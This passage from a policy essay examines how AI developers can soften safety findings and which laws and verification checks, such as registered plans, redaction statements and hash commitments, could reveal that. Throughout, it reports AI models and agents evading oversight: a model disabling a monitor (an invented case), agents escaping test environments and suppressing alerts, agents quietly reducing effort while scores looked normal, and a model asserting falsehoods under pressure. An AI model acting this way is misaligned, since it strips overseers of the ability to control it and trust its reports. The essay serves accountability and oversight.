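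Bengio's team described one disagreement more clearly in 2024 than in 2026. In the interim report, they wrote that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, they wrote that it was "plausible" that progress would slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. Almost nobody could disagree with that, and a reader can't tell whether experts were divided or unsure. The team evidently saw the problem, because they used new scenarios and forecasts to be more specific elsewhere in the 2026 edition. Even a rough count of how many of the experts favoured each outcome would have been more informative to policymakers than "plausible".

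## Legal limits on misleading or incomplete disclosure

Most of the publication rights described so far come from contracts, company policies or informal promises, which the parties can change. A law can set a minimum that a developer can't negotiate away. Several laws now apply to what AI companies publish about safety, and some are much older than the industry.

| Rule or case | Status in early December 2026 |
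|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding, with fines possible since August 2026; signing the code is voluntary |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Investigation only |
| California's and Florida's lawsuits against OpenAI | Unproven allegations |
| White House accord | Voluntary |

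### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its important duties fall only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

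*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under that framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in a system card. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human supervision, or a model evading control.

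Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their framework. Neither ban covers a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Under California's SB 53, a developer can redact the documents it must publish only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike METR's tests for redactions, the law's rules don't depend on whether the missing information is material, and no outsider has to confirm the developer's reasons. But because the developer must keep the full text, the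 state's attorney general could later compare it with the published version.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments reduced the maximum, added the good-faith exception and took assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosures. Summaries of those assessments now go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't get them through a records request.

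### A system card that omits a failed test

Suppose the developer in the invented monitor case is a large one, and its system card doesn't mention that the model switched off the monitor in 46 of 200 runs. Whether this breaks SB 53 depends on why the company ran the test and what else the card contains:

| What the developer did | Does SB 53 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ran the test as a catastrophic risk assessment under its framework, then left out the result | Yes, because it must summarise the results |
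| Ran the test as separate research and published nothing about it | Probably not |
| Did the same, but wrote "we found no attempts to evade oversight" | Probably, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| Published the 23% but not the 35% | Unclear, because the law asks only for a summary |
| Wrote the 35% into the card, then cut it as a trade secret | Yes, and it must justify the cut and keep the original |
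| Finished the test a week after release | Probably not, unless it substantially modifies the model |
| Used the model only internally | The state gets a summary of any risk assessment, but the public doesn't |

The second row shows the biggest gap. Developers write their own frameworks, so they largely decide which tests have to appear in the card. A company could also argue that switching off a monitor during programming tasks does not come close to posing a risk of 50 deaths. If the missing test had measured how often the model flatters users or gives bad medical advice, SB 53 would almost certainly not apply.

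The redaction rule has a similar weakness, because it doesn't cover a number that the company never wrote into the card.

The good-faith exception protects honest mistakes, which may include the inaccurate sentence about Anthropic's staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. A prosecutor would also have had to show that the error mattered to the reported risk, and Anthropic could have pointed out that METR agreed with its overall conclusion. The exception requires reasonableness as well as good faith, so it may not protect a drafter who sincerely writes "no attempts to evade oversight" without asking the team that tests for it. No court seems to have decided how much checking the law requires.

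In a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one critic objects that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a problem for interviews, blog posts and voluntary research, where silence is usually the safest option. It matters less for system cards, because a large developer cannot legally stay silent about the assessments under its framework. Requiring developers to publish specific results therefore probably protects against softened findings better than punishing misleading statements does.

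### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act will soon impose similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The company in the monitor case would therefore gain little by looking for differences between the two states' reporting rules.

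The amendment may have weakened the rule on omissions. The National Law Review described an earlier version that banned knowingly false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the final version as banning materially false or misleading statements, as in California. A court could still find that a statement misleads because of what it leaves out, but an explicit ban on omissions would have made that easier to argue.

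New York's law mainly adds a dedicated oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, a regulator used to examining companies. Its penalties are also higher for repeat offenders, at up to $3 million for violations after the first. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

### Two versions under the European code

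The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to show that they comply. Most leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter that year, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

Under the code, a developer writes a full report on each model for the European Commission's AI Office. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office gets it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the monitor test was relevant, the office should see both the 23% and the 35%, and some of the transcripts.

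The public may see far less, because signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary has to describe the results only at a high level, so "the model sometimes interfered with monitoring" might be enough. Signatories can also remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their safeguards, and the code doesn't require them to publicly note each removal.

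This arrangement makes it riskier to mislead the regulator but does much less to protect other readers. Officials could notice that a summary is milder than the full report, but they have to keep companies' secrets, and the code doesn't oblige them to warn the public. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules or for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests for information.

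The code is stricter than SB 53 about outside evaluators. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find suitable evaluators despite searching early. SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose how far outsiders were involved, so a developer that involved none could lawfully say so.

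The code also limits how long companies can delay publication by evaluators who study a model after release. Companies may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules, including the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase systemic risk. Few of the contracts described earlier set such a clear limit. The code calls for companies to include outside evaluators' reports in what they send to the AI Office, while letting the evaluators control publication. But it leaves existing confidentiality agreements in place, so a restrictive contract can still keep a finding from the public.

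### Consumer protection

Consumer protection law covers a much wider range of safety claims than SB 53 does. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if nobody is at risk of dying. If a developer advertised a model as reliable under supervision without disclosing that the model often switched off monitors, the FTC could argue that customers needed to know this.

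The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported the demands on 15 October. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic's filing describes a demand for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026).

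These demands are compulsory, so the FTC can obtain drafts and emails that outside evaluators could only request. The agency has not publicly accused either company of misleading anyone, and it may close the inquiry without doing so.

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, and the state's attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press article *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). This allegation is unproven, but if Florida can prove it, it would be a clear case of softening safety findings.

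California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

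The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The older laws may fit better because nobody seems to have died or been injured in the attack, SB 53's penalties are small, and the unfair competition law doesn't require the state to connect each statement to a catastrophe.

Companies' lawyers have probably noticed that these cases cite frank disclosures. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California's attorney general cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, which is close to the invented finding. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), which four nonprofits filed against five developers in November, quotes both executives' warnings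 about AI and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

Using a company's admissions as evidence against it is reasonable, especially if the company continued doing something it knew to be dangerous. But this also gives a lawyer reviewing the next paper on monitors a stronger reason to object to it. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating prompt, complete disclosure as a reason for leniency.

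### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and expected trading to start the next day. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, calls the sale the largest initial public offering on record and reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to list until next year. American securities law also bans fraud in sales of private companies' shares, but a public offering gives far more people a reason to sue and makes some claims easier to prove.

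Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration document misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules required or that was needed to make the document not misleading. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. If a misleading safety statement in the document caused the price to fall 10% below $83, and the buyers of all 980 million shares still held them, their losses would be about $8.1 billion (980 million × $8.30), or roughly 8,100 times the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation. Actual settlements are usually much smaller, and the company can argue that something else caused the fall.

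A system card isn't part of that document. Investors who sue over a card would generally have to use the broader rule against securities fraud and prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that a company can violate the part of this rule on misleading statements by telling a half-truth, but not by silence alone. A company might therefore be safe leaving the monitor test out of a card, but might not be if the card also says that "the model respects oversight." An opinion such as "we believe the risk is very low" can also mislead investors if the company hides facts that undercut its basis.

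Anthropic's registration document shows how these rules can prompt disclosure. In it, the company disclosed a pause of more than a month in training its next base model and described how four models had broken out of test environments, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the document's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

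Warnings to investors can be frank without being very informative. The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to about 94 pages, and companies have a legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

The statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated research is a harder case. Some American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. If Anthropic had known that it was past the threshold, "may" could have been misleading in the same way, but nothing public shows that it knew. METR's main estimate was slightly below two, with a wide range on both sides, so the company could reasonably say that it was unsure.

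Securities law also protects investors, not the public. A finding that would alarm a hospital may not be material to shareholders if it wouldn't affect sales. Google's parent company had been publicly traded for 16 years when its lawyers edited Carlini's privacy paper, so being publicly traded doesn't prevent a company from softening its research.

### Employees who object

Employees are the people most likely to know that a system card omits a failed test, but OpenAI's exit agreements gave former staff a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, reported that people leaving the company risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it and never to reveal that promise. For many of them, that equity was most of their wealth.

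Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. It later published a policy on raising concerns, which confirms that staff may report to regulators. Ordinary confidentiality agreements stayed in place, so former employees could now criticise OpenAI but still couldn't publish the 35% figure.

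Under SB 53, a developer can't punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also can't use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

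SB 53 defines "covered" employees as only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) expresses in its title the critics' view of the late amendments that narrowed the law. That view is somewhat too harsh, because SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that protects any employee who reports a violation to the authorities. A communications officer who saw colleagues delete a required test result, for example, could use the older law.

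The bigger weakness is that many forms of softening findings are legal. If the monitor test was separate research, leaving it out may not break any law, and an employee would have to argue that the omission reveals a danger of catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or evaluators such as METR. It doesn't cover contractors either, so an evaluator's staff depend on their contracts and other laws.

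Other laws fill some of these gaps. US federal law protects employees of listed companies, and in some cases their contractors' employees, when they report suspected fraud on shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, can pay people whose information leads to large penalties. Anthropic's listing therefore gave its staff a new legal route for reporting misleading safety claims. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also protect contractors and former workers, and sometimes allow people to go to the press if the authorities fail to act.

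### What remains voluntary

In the United States, evaluators' right to publish still depends mostly on their contracts. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to give evaluators access, give up a veto over what they publish or let an outsider write a redaction statement. It also doesn't regulate how companies review their employees' research papers, unless a paper contains a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

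In the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, which covers part of this gap. But a company can work with an evaluator and still approve every sentence of the evaluator's report, as OpenAI's earlier contracts with METR show. The accord could still have some indirect legal effect, because the FTC could treat it as deception if a company told customers that it followed the pledge and secretly didn't.

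Congress could make some of these promises binding or weaken the state laws. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported in mid-November that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic had not passed. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

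Attempts to override state AI laws have had mixed support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. If Congress overrode SB 53 with a law that required companies to publish every relevant test result, that would be an improvement. But if the new law removed the states' reporting duties and kept only a ban on false statements, companies would again be safest disclosing nothing.

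## Ways to show that a finding was not softened

Laws set a minimum for disclosure, but they rarely let readers check whether a report is milder than the evidence behind it. Evaluators and developers can voluntarily provide the information readers need to do so, and some have started to. A determined company could get around any one of the checks below, so they work best together.

### Plans registered before testing

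Researchers register a study by depositing a dated plan before they collect data. In the invented monitor case, the plan might specify 200 programming tasks on the new model and its predecessor, a count of the runs in which each switched off the monitor, and a separate rate for runs whose reasoning contained no hint of a test. If the system card then gave the 23% without the 35%, anyone who compared it with the plan would see that a result was missing. The plan would also fix the denominator and the comparison, so a drafter couldn't quietly replace the predecessor with a competitor's older model.

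Medicine has the most experience with registering study plans in advance. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on their main measure. Researchers had registered all 25 of the later trials, and only 2 of them found such a benefit. Other practices changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the paper. A team at Oxford compared them for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found discrepancies in 58.

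Registration is easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly treat thousands of patients before registering a trial, but a developer can run 200 programming tasks in an afternoon, look at the results and then register whichever plan suits them. A plan is therefore more credible if an outside evaluator deposits it before getting access to the model. Publishing the plan risks it ending up in training data, where the next model could learn to recognise the test. The evaluator can avoid this by depositing the plan in sealed form, using the fingerprints described below. Researchers can still report surprises, which include many important safety findings, as long as they label them as unplanned.

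Anthropic does something similar for its safety goals, though not for its tests. In its public roadmap, Anthropic (2026) moved the target date for the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from 15 May to 30 September. The entry is dated 5 May, ten days before the original deadline. It lets readers see the delay and judge the company's reason, which was that it preferred to spend the resources on another goal.

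A version history is just as useful for risk thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. The new definition is better because it is more specific, and Mowshowitz considers it a reasonable main scenario. But he worries about ignoring other routes to such weapons, and thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to change their rules, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect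 and to log the differences, so outsiders can at least see that a threshold has changed.

### What a redaction statement is worth

In a redaction statement, someone who has seen the missing text tells readers whether it was important. METR put one at the top of its May 2026 industry report, stating that apart from cuts noted in the report, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to ...".

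A sentence like this takes almost no effort to write. It is more useful if the evaluator uses the same wording in every report, because readers will then notice when the sentence is missing or qualified, even if the evaluator can't explain why. This only works if the evaluator can publish the sentence without the company's approval, a right the evaluator should secure before the work starts.

METR's sentence covers only cuts that mattered to its conclusions, so it could be true even if a company had cut a detail showing that its safeguards were the worst of the four. A more useful statement would also give the number of cuts, the reason for each and whether the evaluator agreed with it.

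Developers can make similar disclosures about their own reports. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public risk report and to aim to justify each one briefly. The possible reasons listed are legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, but they are "not limited to" these, so Anthropic could redact something for another reason without breaking its policy.

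The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company redacted one incident in the August report entirely, on public safety grounds. Readers could see from the label that something was missing, but they learned whether it was important from another check, a review of the report by one of Anthropic's own models.

### Counting the companies that leave

No redaction statement covers a company that has left the assessment. To see how much difference silent exit can make, suppose that 100 companies join an assessment and that 20 of them have a damaging finding. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Half of those 20 leave before publication, and everyone else stays:

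| | Companies | With a damaging finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Left unseen | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| In the published report | 90 | 10 | 11% |

The published share is 0.10/0.90, or about 11%, so the industry looks almost twice as safe as it is, even though nobody has changed a word of the report. In general, if a share *p* of companies has a damaging finding and a fraction *q* of those leave, the published share is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). If 90% of the companies with damaging findings left, the report would show only 2.4%.

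Now suppose the evaluator adds that ten of the original 100 companies withdrew. Readers can work out that between 10% and 20% of the companies had a damaging finding, depending on how many of the ten had one. They would then know that 11% could be far too low, though they shouldn't assume the worst, because companies also leave for harmless reasons, such as a change of management.

When there are only a few developers, it is harder to disclose how many withdrew without revealing which ones. If five well-known companies were likely participants and the report covered four, readers who were told that "one company withdrew" could easily guess it was the fifth. An evaluator could instead publish the total number of withdrawals over several rounds of assessments.

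A better solution would be to let companies leave silently only before they see the evaluator's findings. A nervous company could still try the process and back out, but it couldn't leave silently after seeing that its results were bad. It might guess the results from its own tests, so this wouldn't remove the bias completely.

### Drafts, comments and replies

Authors can also publish their drafts, along with every reviewer comment and the authors' reply. The IPCC does this after it finishes a report. Its 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments. Publishing that many takes a lot of work, but it lets anyone look up who asked for a weaker word and what the authors replied.

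This is probably the best way to detect milder wording. But an AI company's reviewers often comment on the details they want to keep secret, so someone would have to redact the comments too. People may also write less candidly if they expect their comments to be published. And a manager who wants "concerns" changed to "considerations" can ask the author by phone, which leaves no written comment to publish.

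A dated changelog takes less work, but it covers only changes made after publication. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the executive summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low". Someone comparing saved copies might have suspected softening. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it was correcting the summary to match the body of the card, and readers can check this against the body.

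Changelogs can also record changes that make a document less reassuring. In Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a changelog entry dated 10 April 2026 narrows a claim about future risk. In an online discussion of the report, a critic called one sentence misleading because it implied that the company could see a way to keep future risk low, which many of its own staff doubted. Anthropic's side replied that the sentence was meant to cover only the specific alignment failures already found in that model. An outside reader of the draft might have caught the ambiguity.

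### Two reports instead of one

When a developer's document includes outsiders' results, the developer decides how prominent they are. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 included a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, says the card reported this and other declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. It calls this the clearest sign that the model was "being presented better than the evidence shows".

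Seven times a very low rate can still be low, so the headline may have been defensible. But if the institute had published the result separately, it could have chosen its own headline and explained how worried readers should be. Separate publication also lets readers see differences in framing. For example, the institute and Anthropic used different denominators in their accounts of the July 2026 incident. METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's reports similarly let readers see corrections.

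The main practical problem is delay. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, but METR's reviews of two of its sections came out more than nine weeks later, on 20 October, and almost twelve weeks later, on 5 November. By then most journalists had stopped covering the report. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers in its formal process are supposed to comment within 30 days.

Anthropic has to use that formal process only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that a public reader couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The chief executive, the official responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is this heavily redacted. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

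Separate reports from the developer and the evaluator are much weaker evidence that a finding was not softened if the developer can veto the evaluator's report. Both reports can also contain the same mistake, because the evaluator often gets its evidence from the developer.

### A second reader with full access

A second reader can compare the complete report with the public version and tell everyone else whether the public version is fair. Michael Wagner had a similar role in the Meta election study. In Anthropic's formal process, outside reviewers get the full text except anything the company must legally withhold. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they want, including any concerns about how the company treated them.

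Anthropic's policy also requires it to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, but they depend on the company for their salaries, so their silence isn't very reassuring.

A reader who receives only the full report can confirm that the public version matches it but can't notice a test that neither version mentions. The reader also needs a log of the tests the developer ran, and wouldn't have to check all of it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer ran 40 tests and left four bad results out of its system card. If the reader picks ten tests from the log at random and looks for them in the card, the chance of finding at least one omission is about 70%:

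1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70

With 20 tests, the chance rises to about 95%. This could take a few days, much less time than repeating the developer's analysis. The developer could defeat it by keeping an incomplete log or choosing a friendly reader. California requires developers to keep the full text of redacted documents, but that doesn't guarantee a complete log of tests.

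### Signed dissent from inside

Employees who review a safety report know more than most outsiders, and signing their review makes their opinion harder to rewrite. Two named members of Anthropic's stress-testing team signed the internal review of the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage. Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft on 20 August, sent it to that team and METR, and then edited it in response to their reviews and in coordination with them. The edits probably improved the report, but they also addressed some of the criticism before publication, so readers would have learned more from a list of the original objections.

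The company's current policy requires it to send internal feedback to the executives who approve a risk report, and afterwards to the board and the Trust, but doesn't commit it to publishing that feedback. According to the review by Anthropic's model, the August decision to raise the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A signed statement from the people who opposed the change would have been valuable, even though they wanted the more reassuring rating.

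A regulator can publish a dissent without letting the dissenter control the outcome. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration was considering aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. It published a statistical reviewer's objections alongside its clinical staff's more favourable assessment, so outsiders could see what the disagreement was about. The agency approved the drug in 2021.

A lack of dissent is weak evidence that everyone agreed, because the company chooses the reviewers and decides whom to promote, and a reviewer may prefer to win small changes privately. Anthropic's policy removes one obstacle to dissent by banning non-disparagement agreements that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

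### A fingerprint of the draft

Readers who rely on a second reader or a dissenter still need to trust someone's account of the original draft. An evaluator can reduce the need for that trust with a cryptographic commitment, which proves that a text existed by a certain date without revealing it. Robert Hooke used a crude version in 1676, when he published his law of springs as the anagram "ceiiinosssttuv". He revealed the Latin sentence behind it two years later. The anagram kept others from stealing the idea in the meantime and let him show that he already had it in 1676.

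The modern method uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing "23%" to "22%" gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash, or to find two texts that share one. The evaluator deposits the draft's hash in a dated public log before the company reads the draft. If the evaluator later publishes the draft, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the log.

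A single hash stops being useful if the company redacts a sentence, because readers no longer have the whole text to check. The evaluator can instead hash each paragraph separately. But a reader could still uncover a short redacted paragraph by hashing guesses and comparing the results. If the reader guesses that it says "The rate was __%", trying every whole number from 0 to 100 takes only 101 attempts. The evaluator prevents this by adding a long random string, called a salt, to each paragraph before hashing it.

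Suppose the draft about the monitor has eight paragraphs, with the 23% in the third and the 35% in the fourth. The evaluator salts and hashes each paragraph to get H1 to H8. It then hashes these in pairs, so H1 and H2 give H12, H3 and H4 give H34, and so on. It hashes the four results in pairs to get H1234 and H5678, then hashes those two together to get the root, which is the only hash it deposits.

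The company then redacts the fourth paragraph. The evaluator publishes the third paragraph with its salt and three further hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. A reader can now check the third paragraph:

| The reader hashes | And gets |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 3 with its salt | H3 |
| H3 with H4 | H34 |
| H12 with H34 | H1234 |
| H1234 with H5678 | The root, which should match the deposited one |

If anyone had changed even a comma in the third paragraph, the root wouldn't match. Each further hash doubles the number of paragraphs the method can handle, so three are enough for eight paragraphs and ten for 1,024. The fourth paragraph stays secret, because its hash reveals nothing useful without the salt, but readers know that it existed. If the evaluator later gave a parliamentary committee the paragraph and its salt, the committee could confirm that it was reading the original.

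The method takes very little computation. The evaluator's contract has to allow the deposit, and the authors have to put confidential details in separate paragraphs so that one redaction doesn't hide half a page. Legitimate corrections also cause a mismatch. If an engineer showed that the monitor had crashed on its own in six runs, the corrected paragraph would fail the check, and the authors would have to explain the change.

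A commitment can't show that the first draft was honest or that a cut was justified. Authors who expect trouble can soften the text before depositing its hash. They can also deposit a harsh draft and a mild one and later reveal whichever suits them, unless the log accepts only one entry per report.

It is unclear whether any AI evaluator commits to its drafts in this way. Researchers have tested related methods for verifying audits. In ZkAudit, a system from 2024, a model's owner publishes commitments to its data and weights and proves mathematically that it has answered an auditor's question correctly, without revealing the data or weights. The researchers tested it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than leading language models. A 2025 prototype called Attestable Audits ran safety benchmarks on a Llama language model inside a protected part of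 a computer that can certify which program it ran. Both methods help show that a particular test was run on a particular model, but they do not prevent a communications officer from rewriting the description of the result.

### A model as the reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic used one of its own models as a second reader for a draft risk report. The Next Web reports that, in a 24-minute review, an instance of Claude Mythos 5 read internal Slack channels (staff chat), documents and code to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

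Claude began by declaring a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It found the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful to the evidence, but made three criticisms, which Anthropic published:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
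- Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude thought the company could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway. Readers therefore got a possibly softened section with a warning about it, which is better than the section alone but not as good as a corrected section.

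The criticism about training data affects how far readers can trust the company's tests, because a model that has seen a test or a discussion of it may behave well for the wrong reason. Mowshowitz also worries that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to influence the results. He notes that Anthropic called the failures in the report only a "representative sample", and that the redacted incident might be worse than the published ones.

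This review had advantages. Claude had broad access that few outsiders would get, and a company could repeat a 24-minute review for every draft. Claude also told the public that the redacted incident was important, which readers could not have learned from the label "public safety".

However, Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and published its verdict. A company in this position could run the review ten times and publish the mildest result. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but readers would need to know how many reviews it ran to rule this out. The published criticisms were also fairly easy for the company to accept, since none of those reported by The Next Web called for a higher risk rating.

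The UK institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, which is one reason to be careful with these models. The August report also describes an experiment in which several Claude agents were supposed to find training data that looked harmless but made models misbehave. One agent wrote in a shared notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones, and others followed its example. The automated scores looked normal, and the researchers took three days to notice. A model reviewing a risk report could reduce its effort in the same way, and a short, polite review would look much like a favourable one.

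Anthropic seems to be making these reviews routine. The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false if it judges the harm to be low. A drafter might therefore get a favourable review by describing a misleading sentence as a minor matter of style.

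An outside evaluator could make such reviews more trustworthy by writing the instructions and receiving every answer directly. It could also test the reviewing model by secretly removing known facts from copies of a report. If METR removed 20 facts and the model detected 18 of the removals, its failure to find omissions in the real report would be some evidence that the report was complete. If it detected only five, readers could ignore its approval. A model from another developer would be less likely to favour Anthropic's account, but Anthropic would presumably hesitate to show its internal messages to a competitor's system.

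### Which checks catch which changes

The table starts with the six forms of softening from the invented monitor case and adds others that have come up since.

| Form of softening | Checks that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Milder words | Published drafts and comments; a second reader; a fingerprint, which shows that a paragraph changed but not how |
| Missing denominator | A registered plan; a second reader with the test log |
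| Dropped result | A registered plan; random checks against the test log; a signed dissent |
| Changed comparison or threshold | A registered plan; a dated version history |
| Late release | A dated plan or fingerprint, once someone reveals what it contained |
| No release | A publicly registered plan |
| Evidence cut but conclusion kept | A redaction statement; a second reader; sealed paragraphs |
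| Bad news in an inconspicuous place | Separate publication by the evaluator |
| Silent exit | The number of companies that left |
| Authors soften their own first draft | None reliably |
| Nobody runs the awkward test | None |

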